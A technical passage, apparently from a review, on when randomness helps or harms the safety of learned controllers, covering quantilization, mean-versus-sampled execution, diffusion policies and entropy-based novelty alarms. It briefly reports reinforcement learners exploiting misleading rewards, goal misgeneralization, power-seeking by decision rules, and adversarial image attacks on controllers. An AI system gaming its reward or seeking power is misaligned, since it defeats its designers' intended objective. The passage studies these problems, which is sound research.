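Even a correctly enforced chance constraint does not limit the size of a violation. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that once a policy has exceeded the limit, the constraint no longer restrains it for the rest of the episode. A car that has used up its damage allowance early in a trip could then drive as recklessly as the reward encourages.

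Castellano and colleagues consider a limit that must never be broken. For each state and action, they compute the smallest remaining budget that guarantees the controller can stay within the limit. A policy is acceptable exactly when it never takes an action that requires more than the remaining budget. Removing the actions that require too much leaves an ordinary decision problem, which has a deterministic solution.

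### Situations that look alike

A controller without memory may need randomness because it can't tell where it is. Suppose a robot is in a corridor three squares long, with its charger in the middle. It starts at either end with equal probability, and both ends look the same to its camera. If its rule is "go right", it reaches the charger in one move from the left end, but from the right end it pushes against the wall forever. "Go left" fails in the same way from the left end. A robot that tosses a coin before every move always reaches the charger eventually, in two moves on average, though about once in 1,000 attempts it takes more than ten.

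Remembering one move is better than tossing a coin. The robot first goes right. If it still doesn't see the charger, it must be at the right end, so it goes left. This takes one or two moves, 1.5 on average.

More generally, a controller that remembers everything it has observed and done can treat that history as its state. The state then contains everything relevant to its choice, so the argument for a deterministic optimum applies again. Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) note in *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the optimal controllers for classical problems of this kind are deterministic but often need the full history. Finding these controllers is generally intractable because the number of possible histories grows so fast. Designers therefore limit the controller's memory, which can make randomness useful again.

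Flipping a coin is acceptable in the corridor only because a wrong move is harmless. If each end had a staircase instead of a wall, the robot would fall on its first move half the time. The robot that remembers one move would do no better, because it has to make a mistake to learn where it is. A better sensor or a safe way to look around before moving would solve the problem.

### An opponent who predicts the controller

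Memory can't replace randomness against an opponent who knows the controller's program. Suppose a security robot can watch one of two doors each night. Goods worth 3 are behind door A and goods worth 1 are behind door B. An intruder who picks the unguarded door takes everything behind it, and one who picks the guarded door gets nothing.

Suppose a robot can guard one of two doors each night, and the owner loses 3 if an intruder enters through door A unguarded and 1 if through door B. If the robot always guards A, the intruder goes to B and the owner loses 1. Alternating between the doors is worse, because the intruder can wait for a night when A is unguarded. If the robot instead guards A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) if the intruder tries A and p if the intruder tries B. These are equal at p = 3/4, so the owner loses 0.75 on average whichever door the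 intruder tries. No deterministic schedule can reduce the loss below 1 if the intruder knows it.

More randomness doesn't necessarily improve the patrol. Guarding each door half of the time gives the highest policy entropy, but the intruder then goes to A and the expected loss is 1.5, which is worse than if the robot always guarded A. The best random policy also has a larger maximum loss than the best fixed one. It loses 3 on a quarter of the nights when the intruder tries A, whereas always guarding A never loses more than 1. If losing the goods behind A would be a catastrophe, the robot should guard A every night.

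Savas and colleagues consider an observer who tries to predict where a machine will go. Their controller maximizes the entropy of the machine's whole path while keeping expected reward above a threshold. This differs from maximizing policy entropy, because choosing randomly between two commands that lead to the same place makes the actions more random without making the route harder to predict. The reward threshold limits how unpredictable the path can be. If the delivery robot had no cost budget but had to earn at least 8 per trip on average, it could take the slow route at most a third of the time, so an observer who always bet on the fast route would be right at least two-thirds of the time.

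Savas and colleagues prove that a machine with imperfect sensors can't make its path less predictable than one with perfect sensors can. They also show that, for certain designs of the controller's memory, more memory allows more entropy, and so more random behavior.

A machine that is unpredictable to an intruder may also be unpredictable to pedestrians, who need to know what it will do next. A security robot can avoid much of this conflict by choosing its route at random before it sets off and then driving along it predictably.

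An opponent can also turn randomness against the controller. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how small disturbances to camera images affect controllers that learn an internal model of the world. One of the five kinds of disturbance they designed widens the controller's action distribution. They argue that even slight extra randomness can build up into unstable forces, missed contacts or inaccurate reaching.

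The tests covered four controllers on 20 simulated tasks. The entropy-raising disturbance was the most damaging in 28 of the 80 combinations, and a disturbance that lowers the controller's estimate of future reward was the most damaging in 32. On ten robot arm tasks, the most robust controller had an average success rate of 87% under random image noise but only 47% under the entropy-raising disturbance, over the same range of strengths. Filtering the images recovered only part of the loss, and less when the disturbance was designed to account for the filter.

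These results don't prove that random actions caused the failures, because a disturbance that widens the action distribution can also move its centre, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects. Deterministic controllers can also fail, since a disturbance can push their single action in the wrong direction.

### When the objective itself is wrong

Randomness can also limit the damage from a flawed reward function. If the designer of a delivery robot rewards only speed and forgets to penalize driving through a playground, a thorough search for the fastest route may well find one that crosses it. The harder the controller optimizes, the more likely it is to find such gaps in the reward function.

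Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions the designer trusts, such as what humans usually do. It ranks these actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted behaviour, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action in the trusted distribution.

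A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. If D(a) is the trusted probability of an action, Q(a) the quantilizer's and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm that the reward function misses, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted behaviour, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is probably fine even if nobody has checked the apples, whereas a flawed criterion might select the rotten one every time.

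Suppose human couriers use 1,000 routes equally often, and the reward function scores the routes from 0.1 to 100 in steps of 0.1. The highest-scoring route does 100 units of harm that isn't reflected in the score, and the others do none.

| Fraction q | Average score | Chance of the harmful route | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50.05 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 95.05 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99.55 | 10% | 10 |
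| 0.001 (best score only) | 100 | 100% | 100 |

Going from imitation to q = 0.1 nearly doubles the score, but the next step adds only 4.5 points. Both steps multiply the harm by ten.

The guarantee depends on randomness. A deterministic rule puts all its probability on one action, and if couriers take that action once in 1,000 trips, the rule can cause 1,000 times as much harm as they do. With continuous actions, this multiple has no limit. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that controllers that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to humans have the same problem, because they too settle on a single action.

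*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to a controller whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The controller visits every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If 200 states appear good, ten of them only because of a broken sensor, the controller ends up in a bad state 5% of the time. A controller that chose the state with the highest observed reward might end up in a bad one every time.

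Carey also proves that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much the reward function can underestimate an action. For example, some human drivers slow down near schools, and a reward for speed doesn't count the benefit. A quantilizer that ranks drivers by speed discards this behaviour, so its performance can fall further below the human average than the bound allows. If hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

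Carey tested controllers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward when its real task was to stay up and move ahead. Quantilizers outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks because the reinforcement learners exploited the misleading reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitation on the hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a car task and a pinball game, even though pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied.

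The hopper result is weak evidence for acting at random. The quantilizer learned from the demonstrations that scored highest on the misleading reward, then executed the average of its predicted movements instead of sampling one at random. The improvement therefore came from selecting better demonstrations.

### Objections to quantilization

The bound is relative to the trusted behaviour, which may be harmful. If human drivers crash on one trip in 100,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could crash on one in 1,000 without violating the bound. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. It also cautions that lowering q is tempting because it seems to improve performance until the controller fails, possibly without warning.

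The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the benefit is probably not worth the risk when the trusted distribution is a model that imitates humans. Choosing from the top 1% is roughly as selective as taking the best of 100 attempts, but it can multiply the harm by 100. The essay suggests that developers would gain more capability by training a larger model for longer.

Repeated choices are a more serious problem for a controller that acts many times a second. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.1 at every step, a particular sequence of n actions can become 10^n times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Suppose a crash requires five risky actions in a row, and human drivers take each of them 1% of the time, independently. Humans would then complete the sequence once in 10 billion attempts, and the quantilizer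 could do so once in 100,000.

A car's earlier steering affects what its next command does, so the total harm can compound beyond the factor of ten that would hold if each action's harm depended only on that action. A designer can avoid this compounding within a trip by quantilizing once over complete driving policies, as in Carey's formal setup. That requires a trusted distribution over complete policies, which is harder to obtain than one over single actions.

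*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer that can modify itself or build other controllers has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. MIRI answers that handing decisions to a maximizer would be a bizarre action under a sensible trusted distribution, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it examines for a tendency to seek power, so random choice alone doesn't remove that concern.

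*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an algorithm that avoids maximization without a trusted distribution. The user gives a range of acceptable expected totals, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, and the algorithm chooses action probabilities that keep the expected totals in that range. Many policies usually qualify, so the designer can choose among them to favour cautious actions. Like a cost budget, the guarantee applies only to averages, and it assumes an accurate model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state.

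## Sampling an action or executing the most likely one

Many designers use randomness only for training. The controller samples its actions from a distribution while it learns, but once deployed, it always executes the centre of that distribution. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) calls this approach fairly common and describes it as switching off the noise.

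Executing a policy's most likely action instead of sampling one often makes a machine safer. Massiani and colleagues showed that this action, the policy's mode, can be perfectly safe when its samples are not. But the deterministic controller is different from the one that ran in training. If 99% of sampled runs stayed within a limit, the deterministic controller may do better or much worse once deployed.

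### Mean, mode and sample

The mean of a Gaussian is also its mode, so there is only one obvious action to execute. With other distributions, the mean and the mode can differ, so the choice between them matters. An example is the policy that swerves ten degrees left or right around an obstacle with equal probability, with a standard deviation of half a degree around each angle. If any angle within five degrees of straight ahead leads to a crash, a sampled angle almost never causes one, because it would have to be ten standard deviations off. The mode is at one of the two peaks, so executing it also avoids the obstacle. The mean is straight ahead, so executing it causes a crash every time.

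A single Gaussian can't represent passing on both sides. If a designer fits one to data from human drivers who passed on each side equally often, its mean is zero and its standard deviation is about ten degrees. Sampling from it causes a crash 38% of the time, and executing its mean always does. Training on reward usually avoids this, because crashes push the mean to one side, but plain imitation rewards only closeness to the demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem for a robot hand that has learned to pick up a cup by its handle or its rim. The average of the two movements may not be a valid grasp.

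Always executing the most likely action has weaknesses too. If the policy gives the left side 51% and the right side 49%, a little camera noise can reverse the order, making the controller switch sides from one step to the next. The most likely action also depends on how the software divides movements into commands. If three commands that move a robot left have a probability of 20% each and one that moves it right has 40%, the most likely command is to go right, even though the policy assigns left a total probability of 60%.

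Even a Gaussian causes trouble if the software squashes its output into the motor's range, as SAC usually does. Suppose the tanh function squashes a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 into the range from −1 to 1. The squashed distribution has peaks near −0.96 and 0.96, where commands are about twice as likely as near zero. Software that executes the squashed mean therefore sends the motor a command of zero, the least likely value between the two peaks.

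### When the most likely action does worse

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares sampling an action with always taking the most probable one. The tests covered six controllers for each of eight simple video games with program-generated levels. All the controllers were trained using PPO with little compute. The table shows average scores for four of the games on levels the controllers had not seen in training.

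| Game | Sampled action | Most probable action | Uniformly random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Coinrun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| Fruitbot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

In Miner, the same controller scored five times as much as random play when it sampled its actions, but half as much as random play when it took the most probable action. In Fruitbot, taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other.

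To explain the Miner result, Keshari suggests that a deterministic controller can repeat a failing sequence of moves forever, like the robot stuck against the corridor wall. Keshari also tested whether duplicate commands were the cause, by adding up the probabilities of equivalent commands before choosing. This didn't raise Miner's score above random play, which makes the repetition theory more likely but doesn't prove it. A wrong move in these games does little harm, but outside games a machine that gets stuck is often safer than one that keeps trying.

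Random choice also reduced violations in some tests of controllers trained only on recorded data. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) conjectures that this happens because such a controller can wrongly rate an action missing from its data as safe and highly rewarding. A deterministic policy then takes that action every time, while a stochastic one takes it only sometimes. Taking it less often helps keep average cost within a limit, but helps much less if a single bad action is fatal.

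### The execution gap

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, derive a bound on how much worse the deterministic version can be. Their controller manages a heavy-duty hybrid powertrain, in which an engine recharges the battery. The battery must end each trip between 54.8% and 55.2% full. The violation is the distance between the final charge and this band, and it is zero inside the band. The bound is

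ξ_det ≤ ξ̄ + ½ C Σ_t tr(V_t),

where ξ_det is the violation when the controller executes its mean commands, and ξ̄ is the average violation over sampled runs. V_t is the covariance matrix of the noise at step t, and its trace, tr(V_t), is the sum of the variances of the separate commands. The constant C limits the curvature of the function that turns a whole sequence of commands into a final charge.

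If that function is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the commands, C is zero and the last term vanishes. Positive and negative errors then cancel on average, so the deterministic run ends exactly at the average of the sampled runs. Its violation can't exceed their average violation and may be smaller. If half of the sampled runs end 0.3 percentage points above the band and half end 0.3 below it, their average violation is 0.3, but the deterministic run ends in the middle of the band.

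Curvature prevents this cancellation. A battery wastes energy in proportion to the square of its current, so random fluctuations in the current increase the average loss. Suppose the fluctuations use an extra 0.0001 percentage points of charge per step, or 0.5 points over a trip of 5,000 steps. A policy that has learned to finish at 55% with the noise will finish at 55.5% without it, which is outside the band. In this example, the shift equals the last term of the bound.

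The variances add up over the trip, so even a nearly straight function can leave a large gap. For a single command with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variances sum to 80 over 8,000 steps. The last term then stays within the band's tolerance of 0.2 percentage points only if C is below 0.00005.

The bound assumes that the commands are a fixed sequence plus independent noise, but in a feedback controller early noise changes the state and therefore the later commands. It also assumes that the engine's on/off decisions stay fixed, although deterministic execution can change those too.

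Rownak and colleagues trained their own method and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, ten times each. Near the end of training, 99.7% of sampled runs with their method and 99.9% with PPO ended inside the band. They then ran the deterministic versions with 32 weightings of fuel use, wear and emissions. The table shows how many of the 32, on average, ended inside the band.

| Route | Used in training | Rownak and colleagues' method | PPO with Lagrange multiplier |
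|---|---|---|---|
| HHDDT | Yes | 23.2 | 15.9 |
| HWFET | Yes | 31.9 | 25.0 |
| FDDR-1 | Yes | 31.7 | 27.9 |
| FDDR-2 | Yes | 31.6 | 30.6 |
| PDMHC | No | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| FDDR-3 | No | 26.7 | 5.1 |

The largest difference is on a route that neither method had trained on, so it partly reflects unfamiliar driving conditions. The highway route, HWFET, is better evidence of an execution gap. When run deterministically there, two of the ten PPO controllers missed the band with 26 and 30 of their 32 weightings, by 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points, although more than 99.7% of their sampled runs had ended inside it. Running the deterministic controller took little extra effort and revealed a problem that the sampled test did not show.

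### Switching off the noise under a cost budget

Montenegro and colleagues study the same step for controllers with budgets on expected cost. They consider a deterministic policy with added noise of standard deviation σ and show that

|J_det − J_noisy| ≤ L σ √d,

where J_det and J_noisy are the expected costs without and with noise, d is the number of quantities that receive noise, and L limits how quickly the expected cost can change when the policy changes. The same bound holds for the reward. A designer who knows L can therefore train with a budget that is tighter by Lσ√d, and the deterministic policy will meet the original one.

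Halving the noise halves Montenegro and colleagues' bound, but divides the last term of Rownak and colleagues' bound by four. The bounds differ because Rownak and colleagues assume limited curvature, which lets the linear effects of the noise cancel, while Montenegro and colleagues' bound also covers the case in which these effects don't cancel.

Finding L is the hard part, and for collisions it may not exist. Shifting a car's path by a centimetre can turn a near miss into a crash, so the cost jumps from 0 to 1. No finite L bounds such a jump unless something else, such as random gusts, makes the probability of a crash change gradually with the path.

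The designer can also add noise to the policy's parameters once per episode, instead of to every command, and run the resulting deterministic controller until the episode ends. For a robot with 12 motors and a network of 100,000 parameters, this raises √d from 3.5 to 316. But per-step noise no longer makes L grow with the length of the episode.

Montenegro and colleagues also prove that their training algorithm approaches the best deterministic policy within the budget if the noise is small enough. The proof assumes, among other things, that training can't get stuck far from the best policy. The noise must shrink in proportion to the error the designer will accept, and less noise makes learning slower. Halving the error requires roughly 64 to 256 times as much data by their formulas. They acknowledge that such low noise may be impractical.

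The experiments used a simulated swimmer and a simulated hopper, each trained at five noise levels with five runs per level. The noise was then switched off. The resulting change in cost grew with the noise level, as the theory predicts. An intermediate level produced the best deterministic policy that stayed within the budget, because too little noise slowed learning and too much left a large gap between the noisy and deterministic policies.

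On a simpler control problem with a cost on the commands, switching off noise in the actions lowered the cost enough that the deterministic policies consistently met the budget. If the cost is the square of the command, noise adds its variance to the average cost, so removing the noise is bound to lower it. The swimmer's and hopper's costs also measured the energy of their commands, so these tests don't show how removing noise affects collisions.

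### Policies that generate whole plans

Newer robot controllers often avoid the averaging problem by generating a whole sequence of actions from random noise. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) describes one such method, the diffusion policy. During training, the software adds noise to recorded action sequences, and a network learns to predict that noise. During operation, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in several steps, guided by the current observation, until a usable sequence remains. Flow matching, a related method, trains a network to move the noise towards a usable sequence.

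From the same camera image, one draw of the starting noise may lead to a plan that passes the obstacle on the left, and another to a plan that passes it on the right. The machine executes one sampled plan because averaging many plans would steer it into the obstacle, and the most probable plan is hard to compute.

*SpeedAug* (2025) explains that one draw usually produces a "chunk" of actions, which the robot carries out before it draws again. The robot follows one plan within a chunk, but the next draw can produce a different one. *SEAM* (2026) describes this problem for robot arms that plan further ahead than they execute. Each new chunk starts from independent noise, so an arm that has begun to reach for an object from above may receive a plan for grasping it from the side.

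A car that approaches the obstacle for three seconds and replans every half second makes six plans. If each plan picks a side independently and with equal probability, the chance that all six agree is 1 in 32. In practice agreement is more likely, because once the car has moved left, the scene usually favours passing on the left. The risk of switching sides is greatest early in the approach, when both sides still look equally good, or after a disturbance pushes the car back to the middle.

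Longer chunks reduce switching, but they delay the response to anything new. At 20 metres per second, a car that completes a two-second plan before taking new sensor readings travels 40 metres. Blending each new plan with the remainder of the old one makes the motion smoother, but blending a plan to go left with a plan to go right sends the car straight ahead. A designer could instead reuse the same starting noise, or generate several new plans and choose the one closest to the plan in progress. Because both methods favour consistency, they need an exception for when the old plan has become dangerous.

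Generative policies don't always retain several ways of acting. In one experiment in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), ten standard diffusion policies each ended up with only one, which depended on the random seed used in training. The paper's remedy pairs each recorded action sequence with a suitable noise sample during training, so that different noise still leads to different actions. This preserved more ways of acting on all seven tasks tested.

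Speed creates a similar trade-off. According to *Hybrid Consistency Policy* (2025), methods that add fresh noise during refinement preserve several possible actions but are slow, while methods that refine the starting noise deterministically are faster but may lose some of those actions. The paper's method adds noise until the alternatives have separated, then jumps straight to the final action.

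Losing options isn't necessarily unsafe. A car that always passes on the left won't waver, and engineers can test that one manoeuvre thoroughly. The drawback is that the policy may have no other plan if something blocks the left side.

### Predictability and wear

Pedestrians and other drivers see only what a car does, so two controllers with equally low crash rates in simulation may differ in how easy they are to anticipate. Policy entropy measures this poorly because it describes one instant. You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, instead penalize the entropy of the whole sequence of actions, given the sequence of states. A second network tries to predict each action, and the controller receives the reward

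r* = r + α ln q(a_t | s_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t−1}),

where q is the probability that this network assigned to the action actually taken and α sets the weight of the term. Regular, repetitive movements are easy to predict and earn more. The method extends SAC and keeps its entropy reward, so the controller still earns something for varying its actions at each step.

You et al. tested the method on six simulated walking, running and balancing tasks, with 20 training runs each. The walking robots developed steadier, more repetitive gaits than they did with SAC. The table shows how much of its normal reward each method kept when conditions changed after training.

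| Change | Trajectory-entropy method | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass halved | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| Body mass increased by half | 80.3% | 73.2% |
| Strongest noise in the actions | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| Strongest noise in the observations | 78.8% | 77.7% |

The method helps noticeably when the robot's mass changes but hardly at all with strong noise. RPC, an earlier method that limits how much information about the state the controller uses, did slightly better at the highest noise levels.

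The tests don't show that people would find these robots easier to predict, because the prediction network receives the state after the action as well as the one before it. If a car swerves left at random, the network can predict the action well from the car's new position, but a pedestrian has to guess before the car moves. You et al. leave work with humans to future research and note that predictability is a disadvantage in tasks such as poker.

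Random actions can also wear out parts, even when they can't cause an accident. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) lets a policy choose only among feedback controllers known to be safe. When the policy chose at random 10% of the time, it switched controllers 206 times on average. When it always chose at random, it switched 987 times and earned less reward. Neither version violated a safety limit. The paper doesn't measure wear, but nearly five times as many switches would probably put more strain on motors and gears.

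### What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark score is evidence of a machine's safety only if the machine chooses actions in the same way as the tested controller. Keshari examined the published code of twelve projects that used the same set of games. Eleven evaluated their controllers on new levels, and all eleven sampled actions from the type of policy that Keshari studied. Nine of them didn't set this explicitly in the evaluation code, so the developers may never have considered executing the most likely action instead. Sampling is a reasonable choice for comparing algorithms, but the resulting scores don't apply to a product that executes the most likely action.

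Some tests score a driving policy by its average squared distance from what human drivers did, which can favour a dangerous policy. If humans steer ten degrees left or right to pass an obstacle, a policy that drives straight into it has a squared error of 100. A policy that picks a side at random and passes safely has an average squared error of 200, because half the time it picks the opposite side from the human. *Physical AI* recommends checking whether each strategy succeeds and whether the robot keeps to it.

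The number of trained controllers matters as well as the number of test drives, because even thousands of drives with one good controller wouldn't reveal that other training runs can produce bad ones. Two of the ten PPO controllers that Rownak and colleagues trained failed badly on the highway route. If one training run in five produces such a controller, an experiment with three seeds has a 51% chance of missing the problem, and one with five seeds has a 33% chance.

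Showing that failures are rare takes far more test runs than most benchmarks have. If a controller fails with probability p on each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For n = 300, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 runs without a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that the controller fails on less than about 1% of runs. In general, the upper limit on p at this confidence level is about 3/n, so showing that a car crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trips without a crash.

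These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A deterministic controller in a deterministic simulator does the same thing each time it starts from the same state, so 300 runs from that state contain no more information than one. Sampling the actions would make the runs differ, but it would test a different controller. The variation has to come instead from the starting states, the weather and the other road users.

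## Whether a spread-out action distribution reveals an unfamiliar situation

No test programme covers every situation a machine will meet, so engineers also want a warning when a running machine meets an unfamiliar one. Policy entropy could provide this warning with little extra computation, because a stochastic controller already computes its action distribution at every step, even if it always executes the most likely action.

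The hypothesis is that training narrows a controller's action distribution only in situations it has practised, where it has usually found one good action. Its entropy should therefore be low in those situations and still high in ones it never met. If so, a car trained on dry roads would have a narrow distribution over steering angles there and a wide one on snow, and an alarm could go off whenever entropy passed a threshold.

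### Scoring a warning

Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar states but also causes more false alarms. AUROC, the usual measure of a warning score, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose three familiar states have entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar state has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

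An alarm's usefulness depends on how rare dangerous moments are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose an alarm goes off in 95% of dangerous moments and 5% of ordinary ones. If one moment in 100,000 is dangerous, only about one alarm in 5,000 is genuine.

### Familiar and new levels of a game

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, tested the hypothesis on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. They trained a PPO controller 40 times, each time on a different set of four levels, and kept the eight controllers that reached the maximum score. They measured how well entropy separated states in the training levels from states in newly generated levels.

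| Score | Range of AUROC | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy after the first training update | 0.71–0.78 | 0.74 |
| Entropy after the last training update | 0.52–0.76 | 0.63 |

Three standard detectors that work directly on the game images had medians between 0.65 and 0.69. Entropy in the training levels fell as the controllers improved, which confirms half of the hypothesis. But the finished controllers' entropy was often not much higher in new levels than in training levels, and Sedlmeier and colleagues judged entropy unreliable as a warning.

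The better result comes from a network that has barely started to learn the game. A designer could save that early version and run it beside the finished controller as a separate novelty detector, but its entropy would not directly show whether the finished controller can handle the situation.

A new level is also not necessarily dangerous. A controller that has learned to play well in general should be confident in many levels it has never seen, yet that confidence is counted as a missed detection in this test. Sedlmeier and colleagues leave open how to separate new situations that a policy can handle from those it can't.

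### Why training may weaken the signal

Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images, then concentrates on the ones that matter for its score. It may lose features that would distinguish a new level. Another possible reason is that training uses only the states it visits, but the same network weights produce the action distribution in every state. An update that narrows a car's action distribution on tarmac can also narrow it on snow.

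A later CoinRun experiment supports the explanation based on lost features. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that when the coin is always at the far right in training, controllers tend to learn to move right instead of to get the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put the coin in random places and let such a controller call on an expert when the entropy of its action distribution was high. It rarely did so when it came across the misplaced coin. It made most of its calls at the far right wall, often after running past the coin. Calling the expert equally often but at random moments worked significantly better.

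The number of alarms did not help distinguish the changed levels from the training levels either. When Trinh and colleagues set a threshold that triggered on a given percentage of steps in the training levels, it triggered on almost the same percentage in the changed levels.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a second policy, directly on the changed levels, to decide when to call the expert. Given the game image, this policy called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when the coin was absent. Given only the original controller's internal features, it called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no score computed from those features, including entropy, can react to the coin's position.

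Both experiments used a short list of possible actions. For continuous commands such as steering angles, many PPO controllers learn a single standard deviation and use it in every state. Their entropy is therefore the same on tarmac and on snow, so it can't be used to detect an unfamiliar situation.

### Indecision and disagreement

Even a reliable entropy signal would not identify its cause. One remedy is to train several controllers on the same task, with different starting weights or different samples of the data, and compare them. For an ensemble of M controllers with action distributions π₁ to π_M and average distribution π̄,

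disagreement = H(π̄) − (1/M) Σ H(π_i).

The first term is the total entropy and the second is the average entropy of the individual controllers. The table applies the formula to two controllers that can each steer left or right. With two actions, the highest possible entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Controller A, left/right | Controller B, left/right | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
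|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total entropy is the same in the first three rows. When both controllers are undecided, the two directions may be equally good, or the outcome may depend on chance, and more training data might change nothing. When each controller is certain of a different direction, training has not determined which to choose, which is typical of epistemic uncertainty. In the last row, both numbers are zero even if steering left leads into a ditch. Similarly, two CoinRun controllers that have both learned to run right would agree completely as they passed the coin.

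Disagreement can also cause false alarms. If an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road, one controller may always pass on the left and the other always on the right. Both are correct and the situation is familiar, but they disagree completely. An ensemble that predicts facts, such as where the car will be a moment later, largely avoids this problem because the data support one answer.

Evidence from outside robot control suggests that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful but imperfect. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026), a study of gyroscope correction for spacecraft, found that ensemble variance separated normal from disturbed conditions with little overlap, while estimated aleatoric uncertainty overlapped much more. For photographs of faces, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating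 Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) found that aleatoric uncertainty was better at identifying expressions that people interpret differently, with an AUROC of 0.897. Epistemic uncertainty was better at detecting corrupted images, but with an average AUROC of only 0.599.

An ensemble's disagreement can also stop tracking its prediction errors far from the training data, where a warning is most needed. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 when they were random.

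### When training rewards entropy

The hypothesis assumes that training narrows the action distribution in familiar states, but entropy-regularized training rewards the controller for keeping it wide. Suppose two actions in a familiar state have soft Q-values of 10 and 9. The softmax policy's entropy is 0.0005 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.58 at 1 and 0.69 at 10. An alarm that goes off when entropy exceeds 0.5 would never go off in this state at the lowest temperature and would always go off at the other two, although the Q-values are the same in all three cases.

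A designer can correct for the scale by setting the threshold from the policy's own entropies in familiar states, for example at their 95th percentile. But this doesn't change which states have the highest entropy. On the fenced grid that Massiani and colleagues studied, the controller's entropy can reach ln 4 in the open but only ln 3 beside the cliff. An alarm for high entropy would therefore tend to go off in the open rather than beside the cliff.

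A policy can also have low entropy in unfamiliar states. If errors in the critic's estimates make one of two actions seem better by 5 units, the policy takes it 99% of the time at a temperature of 1. SAC's automatic tuning also makes entropy harder to interpret, because it holds average entropy near a target however much the controller has learned. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested only PPO and did not determine how the choice of algorithm affects the signal.

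A threshold on ensemble disagreement that works for one controller may not work for another. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) set its threshold from expert demonstrations, using an ensemble of Gaussian policies. When the learning controller used a Beta distribution instead, the ensemble's variance often stayed below the threshold, so the method treated nearly everything the controller did as familiar.

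### Checking predictions against what happens

Other detectors do not use the action distribution. Some measure how far the current state is from the training data. Some use dropout, switching off random parts of a network over repeated runs and measuring how much its output varies. Others use a learned dynamics model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and a large prediction error suggests that something has changed.

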